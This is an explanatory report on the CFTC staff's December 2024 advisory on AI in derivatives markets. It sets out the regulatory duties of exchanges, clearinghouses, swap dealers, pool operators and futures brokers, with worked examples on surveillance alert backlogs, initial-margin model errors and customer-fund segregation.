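# The CFTC's December 2024 Staff Advisory on the Use of AI in Derivatives Markets

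## What the advisory is and how it came about

On 5 December 2024, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives trading, published a six-page advisory on the use of artificial intelligence by the firms it supervises. CFTC Staff Letter 24-17 (2024) states that a firm that uses AI has the same legal duties as one that does not. For example, an exchange that uses AI to look for abusive trading must still have enough compliance staff and resources to police its market. A broker can use AI to keep records of customers' money, but it must still hold that money separately from its own. These duties also apply when a firm buys its AI from an outside supplier. Staff also expect firms to assess the risks of the AI they use and to update their policies, controls and systems where appropriate.

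A derivative is a contract whose value depends on a price, rate or event. The two main kinds here are futures, which set a price now for something to be delivered or settled later, and swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest for floating. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC its powers over both. Shares and bonds are regulated mostly by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Behnam (2023), in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference*, put the face value of open futures on US government bonds alone at $2.3 trillion.

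### The firms, and one trade that passes through them

The advisory covers registered entities and registrants. Registered entities are the exchanges, clearinghouses, swap trading platforms and swap databases that make up the market's infrastructure. Registrants are the firms and people who deal in this market with customers, for customers or on their own account. *Back to the Future*, a commentary on the advisory by the law firm Mintz, briefly describes most of them, but it is easier to see what each one does by following a trade.

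Suppose a flour miller fears that wheat prices will rise and wants to buy one wheat future, for 5,000 bushels at $6.00 a bushel. The miller may place the order through an introducing broker, who finds customers and takes orders but does not hold their money. The order then goes to a futures broker (legally a "futures commission merchant"), which collects a deposit from the miller, called margin, and keeps it in an account separate from the firm's own funds. The futures broker sends the order to an exchange (a "designated contract market"), whose computers match it with an offer to sell.

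That seller might be a commodity pool, a fund that trades derivatives with its investors' money. A commodity pool operator runs the fund, and a commodity trading advisor may choose its trades. The miller and the pool do not need to know or trust each other, because a clearinghouse (a "derivatives clearing organization") becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. It settles gains and losses at the end of each day. If wheat closes at $5.90, the miller has lost 10 cents on each of 5,000 bushels, or $500. The miller's broker pays that sum to the clearinghouse, which passes it to the pool's broker. Daily settlement continues until the miller either exits the market by selling an identical contract or holds the contract to expiry and takes delivery of the wheat.

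A swap dealer trades swaps with customers for its own account, sometimes on a swap execution facility, which is a regulated trading platform. The details of the trade go to a swap data repository, a database that regulators can consult. If a swap doesn't go through a clearinghouse, the dealer and its customer may have to post margin directly to each other. Retail foreign exchange dealers, which take the public's money for currency trading, are the last of the firms that staff discuss by name. A footnote also lists floor traders, floor brokers, major swap participants and a few others as registrants, but the advisory gives no examples for them.

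CFTC staff expect that AI "may eventually touch upon all or nearly all aspects" of a derivative's life, and their examples cover many stages of a trade. An exchange might use AI to predict orders and reserve computing capacity for them, which would reduce message delays after a trade. A clearinghouse might use it to find failed trades before settlement, and a pool operator might use a generative model to draft account statements for investors.

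Registered entities work under core principles, which are broad duties written into the Commodity Exchange Act. For example, Core Principle 9 for exchanges requires a competitive, open and efficient market for executing trades, but does not prescribe the software. CFTC Commissioner Johnson (2024) explained in her May *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* that an entity generally has "reasonable discretion" over how it complies with a core principle, unless the Commission has adopted more prescriptive rules. Registrants have no core principles and instead follow regulations for their type of business, such as Part 1 of the CFTC's rules for futures brokers and Part 4 for pool operators. This is one reason the advisory covers exchanges, swap platforms and swap databases in one part, clearinghouses in another, and all registrants in a third.

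### What force the letter has

The directors of the CFTC's Clearing and Risk, Data, Market Oversight, and Market Participants divisions signed the advisory. The Division of Enforcement, which brings cases against firms, did not. Commissioners adopt regulations by vote, normally after a public comment period, but the advisory had neither a vote nor a comment period. According to its closing lines, it represents only the four divisions' views and not necessarily those of the Commission or any other CFTC office.

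In the same closing lines, staff state that they do not intend to create enforceable rights or new binding rules, or to amend existing ones. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (Johnson, 2024), written for a committee meeting in April 2024, notes in a passage on clearinghouses' recovery plans that guidance carries less weight than a rule because it is not binding and the public has no say in it beforehand.

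Staff also call their discussion of the rules "neither exhaustive nor definitive" and say the advisory is "not a compliance checklist". A firm does not break the law merely by departing from the advisory, but working through every rule in it gives no protection either, because a rule that staff left out may also apply.

The advisory matters mainly because the rules it cites are binding. A futures broker whose AI system mixes up customers' money and the firm's own has a problem under the Commodity Exchange Act with or without the advisory. The advisory also gives firms notice of what staff may ask about. It says staff "may" raise AI in routine oversight such as examinations. The press release of the same day, CFTC (2024), is a little firmer, stating that staff intend to monitor the use of AI as part of that oversight. Neither document sets up a separate AI inspection or a register of AI systems,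 or requires a new regular report from firms, although some existing rules require registered entities to notify staff of important system changes.

The third reason the advisory carries weight is that further action may follow. Staff write that changes in the technology could lead them to revise the advisory, issue more guidance or recommend that the Commission propose new regulations. They can only recommend regulations because the Commission alone can adopt them.

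A few sentences go beyond a reminder. Staff write that a firm "should ensure" that someone has reviewed its adoption of AI for compliance with the law, as with any material change to a system or process, but they cite no particular regulation for this. This is best read as describing what an examiner will hope to find. The CFTC would have a case against a firm that skipped the review only if the firm had also broken a rule.

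### What counts as AI

CFTC staff took their definition of AI from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, some six weeks after the advisory appeared. This changes very little in the advisory's legal content, because every duty staff cite rests on the Commodity Exchange Act or the CFTC's own regulations. Staff did use the order's definition of AI, but that definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the revocation did not repeal. The CFTC committee report on responsible AI, discussed below, also took its definition from the 2020 act. The revocation did remove some of the political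 impetus, because the order had encouraged agencies to consider using all their powers against the risks of AI, and staff had named it as one of their reasons for looking into the subject.

The definition is very broad. It does not require a system to learn from data or to be new. Read literally, it covers a decades-old statistical model that forecasts swings in the price of wheat and recommends how much margin a miller should post. The statute goes on to describe how AI systems perceive their surroundings and turn those perceptions into models, which narrows the definition somewhat, but staff did not quote that part. In their request for public comment, CFTC (2024), staff had conceded that a precise boundary between algorithms and AI may be hard to draw, and had asked whether any guidance or rules would need a broader or narrower definition.

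The staff kept the broad definition of AI. This does little harm because the advisory is a reminder of existing rules, which apply to a margin model whether or not anyone calls it AI. The definition would matter much more in a regulation that imposed extra duties only on AI, because the CFTC would then have to say whether older statistical models counted as AI.

### From task force to advisory

The preparatory work took a little over a year. In the November 2023 speech cited above, Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, said that staff would soon announce an internal task force on AI in derivatives markets and that a request for comment would probably follow in the new year. The agency was already using AI itself. That summer, its Division of Data had begun using an AI model to find anomalies in the data that exchanges report, so that analysts would spend less time cleaning it.

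The request came out on 25 January 2024. In *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section*, delivered the next day, Behnam (2024) credited it to the new task force. The press release, CFTC (2024), names the Office of Technology Innovation and the four divisions that later signed the advisory.

It contained 20 numbered questions, most with several parts. The first eight dealt with uses. Staff wanted to know, among other things, how far firms let AI choose trades and send orders on its own, whether a person supervises it, and whether programmers were taking steps to prevent harmful interactions between AI systems. The other twelve dealt with risks: who in a firm is responsible for its AI, what happens when nobody can explain a model's output, whether too few suppliers provide the models, and whether AI makes manipulation easier to commit or harder to prosecute. The CFTC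 (2024) comment file lists 26 replies, from trading firms' associations, exchanges, crypto and software companies, and public interest groups such as Better Markets and Public Citizen.

Staff say the comments helped inform the advisory, but they do not summarize them. The advisory also omits several subjects staff had asked about. It does not address how much freedom a firm may give an AI system to trade, and it has nothing specific on bias, dependence on a few suppliers, or models that nobody can explain.

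Two of the CFTC's outside advisory committees were also working on AI in the spring of 2024. One of them, the Market Risk Advisory Committee, met on 9 April, and CFTC staff later cited the transcript, CFTC's *Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC)* (2024). Gary Kalbaugh, a lawyer at the bank ING, presented a preliminary work plan on behalf of a subcommittee that had first met only on 15 March. Under the plan, the subcommittee would survey firms in CFTC markets on how they use AI, on either a voluntary or a compulsory basis. It would also consider recommendations to the CFTC, which could include issuing new guidance, advisories or rules, or leaving the existing framework alone.

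The subcommittee had chosen a narrower subject than the request for comment, limiting itself to generative AI and to machine learning that trains with little or no human supervision. Members still worried about scope. Jennifer Han of the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and similar managers, noted that people now use ChatGPT to correct the grammar in letters, and asked for agreed terms first. Stephen Berger of the trading firm Citadel pointed to an SEC proposal whose definition, as he read it, would cover anyone "using math in the investment process". Chip Lowry, of a foreign exchange association, wanted the CFTC to talk to the Federal Reserve, whose guidance on checking financial models was written when the models were much simpler. The committee did not vote on the plan and left the subcommittee to develop it further, and the advisory contains no survey.

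The Technology Advisory Committee got further, releasing a report on responsible AI in financial markets on 2 May 2024. The report made five recommendations, which the CFTC (2024) release on it lists with their purposes. Like all such advice, they did not bind the Commission. They compare with the advisory as follows.

| What the committee recommended | What became of it in the advisory |
|---|---|
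| Hold a public roundtable and consult regulated firms about the AI they use | Staff drew on talks with firms and invite more; no roundtable |
| Consider an AI risk management framework for the sector, following the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Not taken up; no mention of NIST |
| List the existing rules that bear on AI, then analyze the gaps | A partial list; no analysis of gaps |
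| Align AI policy with the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies | Staff cite contacts with other regulators; no common policy |
| Join domestic and international discussions of AI, and fund expertise inside the CFTC | Not addressed |

The last row is hardly a failing, since agencies don't usually settle their staffing in a letter to firms. The CFTC had also already begun to build expertise. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it appointed its first Chief AI Officer, Ted Kaouk, on 1 May 2024, and Kaouk is one of the four directors who signed the advisory.

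The advisory's omission of the NIST framework matters more. The committee thought the framework might lead to a proposed CFTC rule and would give firms standards specific to governing AI systems. The advisory instead refers firms to "generally accepted standards and best practices", the same general standard that applies to their other automated systems. Staff and the committee were closer on whether to add a list of AI risks to the existing risk management rules. The committee had advised against doing so, at least at first, and accepted that those rules probably already cover many of the risks.

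The advisory comes closest to carrying out the third recommendation. The committee wanted the list of rules as a first step, so that the CFTC could see which risks the rules missed and then clarify or amend them. Staff published a list of rules that might apply to the use of AI and stated that it was incomplete. They did not identify any risks that the rules fail to cover, nor did they say that the rules cover every risk.

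## What exchanges and clearinghouses have to check before they use AI

The advisory lists possible uses of AI and the relevant rules, but it does not set out a procedure for bringing a new AI system into service. An exchange or clearinghouse could work through the duties that staff identify in the following order, which is this report's suggestion.

1. Match the planned use to the rules it touches.
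2. Assess the risks of using AI for that job.
3. Update policies, procedures, controls and systems as appropriate.
4. Review the change for compliance with the law.
5. Notify CFTC staff in advance where a rule requires it.
6. Stay responsible for the results, even if a vendor supplies the system.

An exchange or clearinghouse starts with the job that the AI will do. In *CFTC Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Larsen, Bent and Martinez (2024) provide a table that matches each use in the advisory with the core principles and regulations that staff cite for it. The table is a convenient place to begin, but a firm can't rely on it alone because staff's list is incomplete.

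Staff do not prescribe a method for the risk assessment or say who should carry out the compliance review. Law firms have suggested some of the detail. K&L Gates' *CFTC Staff Takes A "Measured First Step" In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises firms to consider documenting each use of AI, the risk assessment behind it and any resulting policy changes, and suggests a new assessment when a firm materially updates a tool. Latham & Watkins' *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that firms may want to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. At a clearinghouse, the compliance review would naturally fall to the chief compliance officer, whom every clearinghouse must have under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

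### Order processing and trade matching

Core Principle 9 applies when an exchange uses AI to predict orders and reserve computing capacity for them. Under this principle, an exchange must keep its market open and competitive and protect price discovery, the process by which buyers and sellers in a central market arrive at a price.

Staff do not explain how such a system could break Core Principle 9, but it could make the market less open without the exchange meaning to favor anyone. For example, the model might learn that a large firm sends thousands of orders at the opening and reserve capacity for that firm's connection. The firm would then hear about its trades sooner than a small competitor hears about its own, and could react first.

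*Compliance With Rules*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), supports the same conclusion, though staff do not cite it for this use. It requires an exchange to give its members impartial access to its markets and services. A sensible check would be to compare message delays for large and small firms before and after the change. The exchange would also have to keep the predictions confidential, since anyone who knew which orders were coming could trade ahead of them. Finally, the system must not let orders skip the exchange's own risk controls, because under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements*, every electronic order must pass through such controls before it trades.

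### Market surveillance

CFTC staff expect AI to help exchanges police their own markets for abuses. The advisory names front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order), wash trading (trades in which nobody really takes on any risk), pre-arranged trading, fraudulent trading, and money passes (trades two parties use to move money from one account to another). The CFTC is also developing AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

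CFTC regulations already require an exchange to have an automated surveillance system. That system must process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day. It must also flag suspicious patterns, compute traders' gains and losses, reconstruct the sequence of events and let analysts run their own searches. An AI tool that only flags patterns could supplement this system but not replace it.

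The exchange needs people too. For the duty to keep enough compliance staff, the advisory cites Core Principles 2, 4 and 12, which concern enforcing rules, preventing disruption and protecting the market and its participants. For swap execution facilities it cites Core Principles 2, 3 and 4 of a separate list. The detailed rules for exchanges add some tests of what "enough" means:

- The exchange must review the size and workload of its compliance staff every year, taking account of trading volume, new products and any sign that work is late.
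- Staff must open an investigation when the exchange has information that gives a reasonable basis for finding that someone may have broken a rule. They normally have 12 months to finish it.
- Staff must write a report whether or not they find a violation, giving the relevant facts and their own analysis and conclusions.

The last of these limits how far an exchange can rely on a model that nobody can explain. A score of 0.97 for "probable wash trade" may justify opening an investigation, but it is not an analysis of the facts.

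An exchange may hand surveillance work to another registered entity or to a registered futures association, an industry body that polices its own members. The exchange remains responsible for the work and must keep enough staff to supervise it. It must also decide for itself whether to cancel trades, bring disciplinary charges or bar someone from trading for disciplinary reasons. A software company is normally neither kind of body, so an exchange that buys an AI tool from one still has to do the surveillance itself.

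### System safeguards and the seven categories

System safeguards are the rules on the reliability, security and capacity of a registered entity's automated systems. The CFTC's *System Safeguards Testing Requirements* (2016), a final rule, defines seven categories of risk that exchanges, swap execution facilities and swap data repositories must address. Six were already in the rules, and the CFTC added the first category, on governance, reasoning that the statute already implied it. The definitions do not mention AI, so the last column below is an interpretation.

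| Category | What the rule includes | What it would mean for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management and governance | Oversight by managers and the board, technology audits, fixing deficiencies | A named manager answers for the system, and the board sees its test results |
| Information security | Limits on access, activity logs, checks on software integrity | Only authorized people can change the model, its training data or its instructions, and a log records what they did |
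| Business continuity and disaster recovery | Backup plans and regular tests of them | Employees can do the job another way if the model or its supplier fails |
| Capacity and performance planning | Monitoring of present and future load, and of the effects of planned changes | The system keeps up on the busiest trading day of the year |
| Systems operations | Maintenance, configuration records, an inventory of authorized and unauthorized software | The entity knows which version of the model is running, can go back to the previous one, and looks for AI tools that employees use without permission |
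| Systems development and quality assurance | Testing before release, approval of changes, management of vendors | A new version has to handle old cases with known answers before it goes live |
| Physical security and environmental controls | Entry to buildings, power, fire protection | The machines that run the model are safe, including those in a supplier's data center |

After a disruption, an exchange should generally be able to resume trading the next business day, and it must also restore other functions, including market surveillance. If it has let go of everyone who could find wash trades without the AI tool, its backup plan may not work.

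In each category the entity must follow "generally accepted standards and best practices", a standard that can rise as the industry improves. When Intercontinental Exchange, a large exchange operator, asked the CFTC to name specific types of penetration test in the corresponding rule for clearinghouses, the agency declined. The CFTC's *System Safeguards Testing Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2016) explains that a fixed list could discourage better methods. But a firm using a new kind of AI may not yet have a generally accepted practice to follow.

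### Testing

The regulation for exchanges, 17 CFR 38.1051, requires five kinds of test. Vulnerability testing looks for weak points in a system, and penetration testing tries to break in from outside and from inside. Controls testing checks that safeguards work. The exchange must also test its plan for responding to security incidents and write an enterprise technology risk assessment, which ranks the threats to its systems and data.

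Exchanges with at least 5% of total US futures exchange volume must test for vulnerabilities at least every quarter. At least once a year, they must test their incident plan, assess their technology risk, and have an outside contractor try to break into their systems. They must test their most important controls at least every three years. Smaller exchanges and swap execution facilities set these frequencies through their own risk analysis.

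The people who test a system can't be the ones who developed it or operate it, except when they are testing the incident plan. This could be awkward for a small firm where only one person understands the AI model. In 2016, the Minneapolis Grain Exchange raised a similar problem with the clearinghouse rule, saying that a small organization may have nobody qualified outside its IT department. The CFTC dropped its plan to require outside contractors for some vulnerability tests but did not let developers test their own work.

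The CFTC defined the required scope of these tests around what an intruder, unauthorized user or insider could do to a system. A surveillance model that misses half of all wash trades because of poor training data could therefore pass a penetration test. Exchanges must look for that problem under the broader requirement to test that systems are reliable, and under the quality assurance category. This means an exchange also has to measure how often its model is wrong, before release and afterwards, as markets change.

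Senior managers and the board must review the test results. The exchange must document each weakness, analyze its risk and decide whether to fix or accept it. It may use a model with known weaknesses if it has recorded its reasons and still meets its other duties.

### How clearinghouses might use AI

Clearinghouses have their own core principles, which go by letters. Staff discuss three groups of uses.

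A clearinghouse might use AI for cyber defense, such as detecting intrusions and finding weaknesses, or to check and update old code. Core Principle I, on system safeguards, plainly applies. Staff also cite Core Principles B, on financial resources, and D, on risk management, probably because a clearinghouse relies on its code to work out whether it has enough money. It must be able to meet its obligations even if the member that would cause it the largest loss defaults in extreme but plausible conditions, a standard set out in vLex's *Enhanced Risk Management Standards for Systemically Important Derivatives Clearing Organizations*.

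Suppose an AI tool rewrites the program that values the bonds members have posted as collateral, and the new version overstates their value by 2%. On bonds worth $10 billion, the clearinghouse would count $200 million in collateral that it does not have. This could happen even if the program ran smoothly and had no security flaw. Running the old and new programs on the same data and comparing the totals would catch the mistake.

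Staff also expect that clearinghouses will use AI in dealing with their members, the firms that clear trades with them directly. A model might check whether members follow the clearinghouse's rules, and a chatbot might answer their questions. Core Principle C, which covers who may become and remain a member, applies to these uses. So does Core Principle D, which requires the clearinghouse to monitor how much it could lose if a member failed. If a model rates a weak member as sound, the clearinghouse could be exposed to a loss without knowing it.

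Staff note that chatbots may have access to data about members but do not explain the danger. If a chatbot could reveal one member's positions in answering another, the clearinghouse would also have a problem under Core Principle I, because its security tests must look for ways to extract data. The safer design gives the chatbot access only to the records of the member asking. Staff think these uses could become more prominent in non-intermediated clearing, where customers deal with the clearinghouse directly instead of through a futures broker.

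The third area is settlement, where AI might validate data, find anomalies before money moves or identify failed trades. Core Principle E requires settlement on time and allows for netting, which combines what a member owes and is due into one payment. A member that owes $500 on one position and is due $300 on another pays $200. If an AI check wrongly rejects the second position as an error, the clearinghouse will ask for $500. If the check holds back both positions for review, the payment may be late. A clearinghouse needs a quick way for employees to overrule the model. This is especially true of a systemically important clearinghouse, whose failure could endanger the wider financial system, because it must plan to recover from a disruption within two hours.

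### When a vendor supplies the system

The CFTC advisory singles out regulation 39.18(d)(2), under which a clearinghouse that outsources keeps "complete responsibility" for meeting the requirements on risk analysis and disaster recovery. It must also employ people with enough expertise to supervise the supplier, so it can't buy an AI system that nobody on its staff can judge.

The next paragraph of the regulation extends the testing duties to outsourced resources and requires proof that they work together with the clearinghouse's own. Where the rules call for an outside tester, that tester must be independent of both the supplier and the clearinghouse. Such tests could be difficult to arrange with a large AI company that has thousands of customers and won't let each of them run test attacks on its computers. The clearinghouse would have to agree with the supplier on access to tests and test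 reports before signing the contract.

Not every accident is a violation, even when the clearinghouse is responsible for it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in 2016 that the Commission was not seeking to hold clearinghouses strictly liable for being attacked. An examiner would check whether the clearinghouse had adequate safeguards and followed them.

The regulation does not explicitly require a program for managing suppliers. *Recommendations on DCO System Safeguards Standards for Third Party Service Providers* (2024), a report by a subcommittee of the CFTC's Market Risk Advisory Committee, recommended adding that requirement. The full committee forwarded the report five days after the advisory. Under the proposal, clearinghouses would have to investigate suppliers before signing contracts with them, identify the critical ones, monitor them and plan how to leave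 them. A clearinghouse that buys AI could sensibly do all this already.

### When an update is "material"

Regulation 39.18(h) requires a clearinghouse to give CFTC staff "timely advance notice" of material planned changes to automated systems that may affect their reliability, security or capacity, and of material planned changes to its program of risk analysis and oversight. For exchanges, swap execution facilities and swap data repositories, staff mention only the notice of system changes, but exchanges must also give notice of changes to their risk program under the *General requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

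The rules set no threshold for when a change is material, and the advisory adds none for AI. A firm can usually identify when it installed a new version of ordinary software. An AI system may change whenever the firm retrains it on last month's trades, a vendor replaces the model behind an online service, or an employee rewrites a few lines of instructions. Notifying CFTC staff of every change would be pointless, but even a small edit can alter the results substantially.

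The best guide to whether a change requires notice is its effect. A firm could run the old and new versions on the same month of data and treat a large difference in results as a sign that notice may be due. It could set and record the threshold for a large difference in advance, and ask CFTC staff about doubtful cases, since the advisory encourages firms to talk to them. It would also need a contract requiring the vendor to warn it before updates, because it can't give advance notice of a change it discovers afterwards.

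Systemically important clearinghouses have a further, somewhat clearer duty. Under the eCFR's *Advance notice of material risk-related rule changes*, they must notify the Commission of certain changes that could affect the risks they present. The related procedure provides for a 60-day review, which the Commission can shorten, and gives examples of such changes, including material changes to the plan for handling a member's default. Some AI changes could fall under this procedure, but a routine model update probably would not.

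### An invented example: 400 unread alerts a day

Suppose an exchange has ten surveillance analysts who can each clear 50 alerts a day, or 500 in total. Its old software raises 300 alerts a day, which they can handle. The exchange then installs an AI tool that raises 900 a day. The analysts clear 500 and leave 400 unread, so after a five-day week the backlog is 2,000.

The new tool may still detect more abuse than the old one. Suppose 5% of the old alerts, or 15 a day, pointed to real abuse, and 3% of the new ones do, or 27 a day. If the analysts pick 500 of the 900 new alerts at random, they will find about 15 real cases a day, the same number as before, and about 12 will go into the backlog.

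The backlog of unassessed alerts most directly raises a problem under the exchange's duty to have enough compliance staff. The exchange must also consider such late work in its annual staffing review, though it would be unwise to wait until then. The duty to investigate is harder to apply because an alert alone may not give a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation, and the exchange can't tell which alerts do until someone has assessed them.

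System safeguards are also relevant. A trial on past trades should have shown the jump to 900 alerts before the tool went live. Replacing the surveillance software probably also required advance notice to CFTC staff. If a routine vendor update caused the jump instead, the need for notice would be less clear, but a threefold rise in alerts is a strong reason to ask whether notice is required.

Going by these rules, an examiner would probably ask to see:

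- the risk assessment, the compliance review and the results of tests before launch;
- daily counts of alerts raised, cleared and left unread, with the age of the oldest;
- the latest staffing review and what managers and the board knew about the backlog;
- the notice to CFTC staff, or the reasons for not sending one;
- the vendor contract and a record of each update to the model;
- a sample of closed alerts and the investigations that followed.

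The exchange could hire eight more analysts to bring capacity to 900 alerts a day. It could also raise the score at which the tool issues an alert, or use a second model to rank the alerts so analysts read the most serious first. The surveillance rules do not require a person to read every alert. But if the exchange discards 400 a day, it should regularly check a sample of them to estimate how much real abuse it is missing.

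## What brokers, swap dealers and fund managers have to check

CFTC staff give examples for registrants in three areas: margin for swaps that don't go through a clearinghouse, disclosure and records, and customers' money. The rules they cite are often more exact than those for exchanges, but the advisory barely describes them.

### Margin for uncleared swaps

Dealers exchange two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers gains and losses that have already occurred. Initial margin protects against further losses while a dealer replaces a defaulted customer's swaps. Staff expect firms to use AI to calculate and collect both.

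The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *CFTC Finalizes Amendments to Uncleared Swap Margin Rules* (2026) explains who must exchange initial margin. The CFTC's rules apply to swap dealers that no bank regulator supervises, when they trade with another dealer or with a financial firm whose group has swaps with an average face value above $8 billion. The flour miller would therefore owe no initial margin under these rules. Dealers under a bank regulator follow that regulator's margin rules instead.

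Under Regulation 23.152, reproduced in eCFR's *Collection and posting of initial margin*, the dealer must collect initial margin by the business day after the trade. It must then recalculate the amount every business day until the swap ends. It may first deduct a threshold of $50 million, a figure that Simpson Thacher still gave in July 2026. The dealer shares this threshold with its affiliates, so if they have already used $20 million of it with the same customer's group, only $30 million is left.

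Staff say that a swap dealer using AI to help collect initial margin must still confirm that the system performs adequately. The system might read the contracts, send margin calls and chase late payments, or it might estimate the margin itself. Staff cite only regulation 23.152, but the tests for a margin model are in regulation 23.154.

CustomsMobile's *Calculation of initial margin* reproduces that rule. A dealer can use a fixed table, under which a commodity swap with a face value of $100 million needs $15 million of margin before any netting. To use a model instead, it needs written approval from the CFTC or a registered futures association, which in practice is the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator. The model must estimate a loss that only 1% of price moves over ten business days would exceed, and use one to five years of data that include a period of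 financial stress.

A dealer must give 60 days' written notice before changing an approved model, or replacing it with an AI model, if the change would materially alter the dealer's margin requirements or the model's assumptions. If a model retrains itself every night, the dealer would have to freeze it between versions or be able to show that retraining made no material difference. Before using a neural network to imitate a slower pricing model, the dealer must satisfy the regulator that any approximation of its risks is appropriate.

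The collection tool also needs updating when the rules change. Dechert's *CFTC Helps Seeded Funds and Qualifies More Money Market Funds as Margin* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 17 August 2026. They treat some new funds as separate from their sponsors' groups for up to three years, which will usually spare them initial margin. They also let dealers accept shares in many more money market funds as margin, at fixed discounts of 0.5%, 2% or 4% depending on how long the fund's investments run. At 0.5%, shares worth $10 million count as $9.95 million. As of July the bank regulators had not made matching changes, so a tool that serves both dealers under the CFTC's margin rules and dealers under the bank regulators' rules needs two sets of rules.

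### An invented example: a 10% error in the model

Suppose a fund's swaps with a dealer require $60 million of initial margin, and none of the $50 million threshold has been used. The dealer must collect the $10 million above the threshold. If its AI model underestimates the requirement by 10%, at $54 million, the dealer collects only $4 million, which is 60% less than it should.

The threshold magnifies the error. The share of collateral lost equals the model's percentage error multiplied by

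required margin ÷ (required margin − threshold).

Here the multiplier is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. If this fund defaulted and replacing its swaps cost the dealer $9 million, the correct margin of $10 million would have covered the loss, but $4 million would leave the dealer $5 million short. For a customer with a requirement of $200 million, the multiplier is 200 ÷ 150, or about 1.3, and the same error would reduce the collateral by only 13%. The dealer should therefore test most carefully the customers just above $50 million, even though they may look the least important.

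Regulation 23.154 requires dealers to validate a model before using it and on an ongoing basis. The validation must be independent of the people who build and run the model, or be independently reviewed. It includes back-testing, which compares the model's past estimates with later price changes. Back-testing would probably take some time to reveal that estimates were 10% too low. If price changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct estimate 1% of the time and one that is 10% too low about 1.8% of the time. Over 250 trading days, that is four or five exceptions instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule doesn't specify how to back-test, and soon after the margin regime began, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Industry friction on initial margin model backtesting* that banks were split over how to do it.

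Benchmarking, which the rule also requires, would work much better, because the dealer would run a second model on the same swaps and see the gap between $60 million and $54 million on the first day. A suitable second model often exists already, since banks typically use an industry standard called SIMM, according to the consultancy d-fine's *Margin Models* (2026).

Even this check fails if the model is sound but an AI tool has left some swaps out of the data. Both models would then give $54 million. The dealer has to compare its list of swaps with the fund's to catch that mistake.

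The dealer shouldn't wait for the fund to object, because a customer has little reason to complain about being asked for too little margin. Regulation 23.152 protects a dealer whose customer refuses to pay, provided the dealer has made the necessary efforts to collect, but it would offer little protection here because the dealer never asked for the right amount. Once validation reveals a material problem, the dealer must promptly notify the CFTC and the NFA and adjust the model so that it collects a suitably cautious amount.

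### Disclosure documents, account statements and records

In the advisory's second example, a commodity pool operator uses generative AI to prepare account statements or update the disclosure document that tells prospective investors about the fund. Part 4 of the CFTC's rules still applies in full. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that AI software may not account for everything Part 4 requires.

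A language model can easily break some of those requirements. Regulation 4.24 prescribes the exact wording of certain warnings, and a model asked to make the document more readable might paraphrase them. The document must also give the pool's break-even point, the profit it has to make in the first year for a new investor to recover the initial investment. If fees have gone up and the model has copied last year's figure, the error won't be obvious from the page. An operator could prevent both mistakes by locking the prescribed text and taking every number from its accounting system.

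The NFA may find an error when the operator files the document for review. If the operator later discovers that the document is materially inaccurate, it has 21 days under regulation 4.26 to send existing investors a correction.

Regulation 4.22 requires pool operators to provide account statements at least quarterly, and monthly for most pools with more than $500,000 in net assets. A person must sign each statement and affirm that, to the best of their knowledge, it is accurate and complete. Operators whose pools admit only certain sophisticated investors can claim lighter requirements.

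The signer can first check that the statement's figures add up. A pool that begins the month with $50 million, takes in $3 million, pays out $2 million and earns $1 million after fees must end with $52 million. But a statement that omits a fee can still add up, so someone also has to compare it with the records of the pool's broker and bank.

Firms must generally keep required records for five years, and swap records for five years after the swap ends. These rules don't mention prompts or model versions, but an operator that doesn't keep the data it gave the model, the draft and the name of the person who approved it may be unable to explain a wrong figure to an examiner. Brokers must also keep written communications that lead to a trade, which would generally include a chatbot's conversation with a customer placing an order.

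### Customers' money

For futures brokers, staff cite section 4d of the Commodity Exchange Act and regulation 1.20. A broker must keep customers' money separate from its own and never use one customer's money to cover another's losses. It must always hold enough in segregated accounts to pay everything it owes customers, and it may add its own money as a buffer.

An AI system might match bank transfers to customers' accounts or calculate the total the broker must hold. Suppose one customer has $6 million with the broker, another has $5 million, and a third owes the broker an unsecured $1 million. The broker must hold $11 million, because the third customer's debt does not reduce what the broker owes the other two. An AI system that adds up all three balances would get $10 million. If the broker holds $10.4 million, it will believe it has $400,000 to spare when it is $600,000 short.

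Checking the bank balance would not reveal an error in the amount owed, because the balance itself is correct. The broker needs a second calculation that follows the formula in the rules. Since the formula is fixed, there is little reason to use a language model for this. AI would be more useful for spotting oddities in a calculation done by ordinary software.

Brokers must make this calculation every business day and report the result by noon on the next business day. They must also notify regulators immediately when they know, or should know, that they are short of the required amount. A broker that relied on the faulty total would unknowingly file false reports.

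### Supervision and risk management

Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a table of the advisory's examples and the rules that staff cite for them. The table does not include regulation 166.3, the general supervision rule, although that rule may be the most likely to matter when AI goes wrong.

Rule 166.3 requires a registrant to diligently supervise how its partners, officers, employees and agents handle customers' accounts and the rest of its regulated business. Software is none of these, so the duty applies to how people choose the AI system, use it and check its output. The CFTC can bring a supervision case without proving any other violation. A firm that let a model write account statements for a year that nobody read could face such a case even if the statements were correct.

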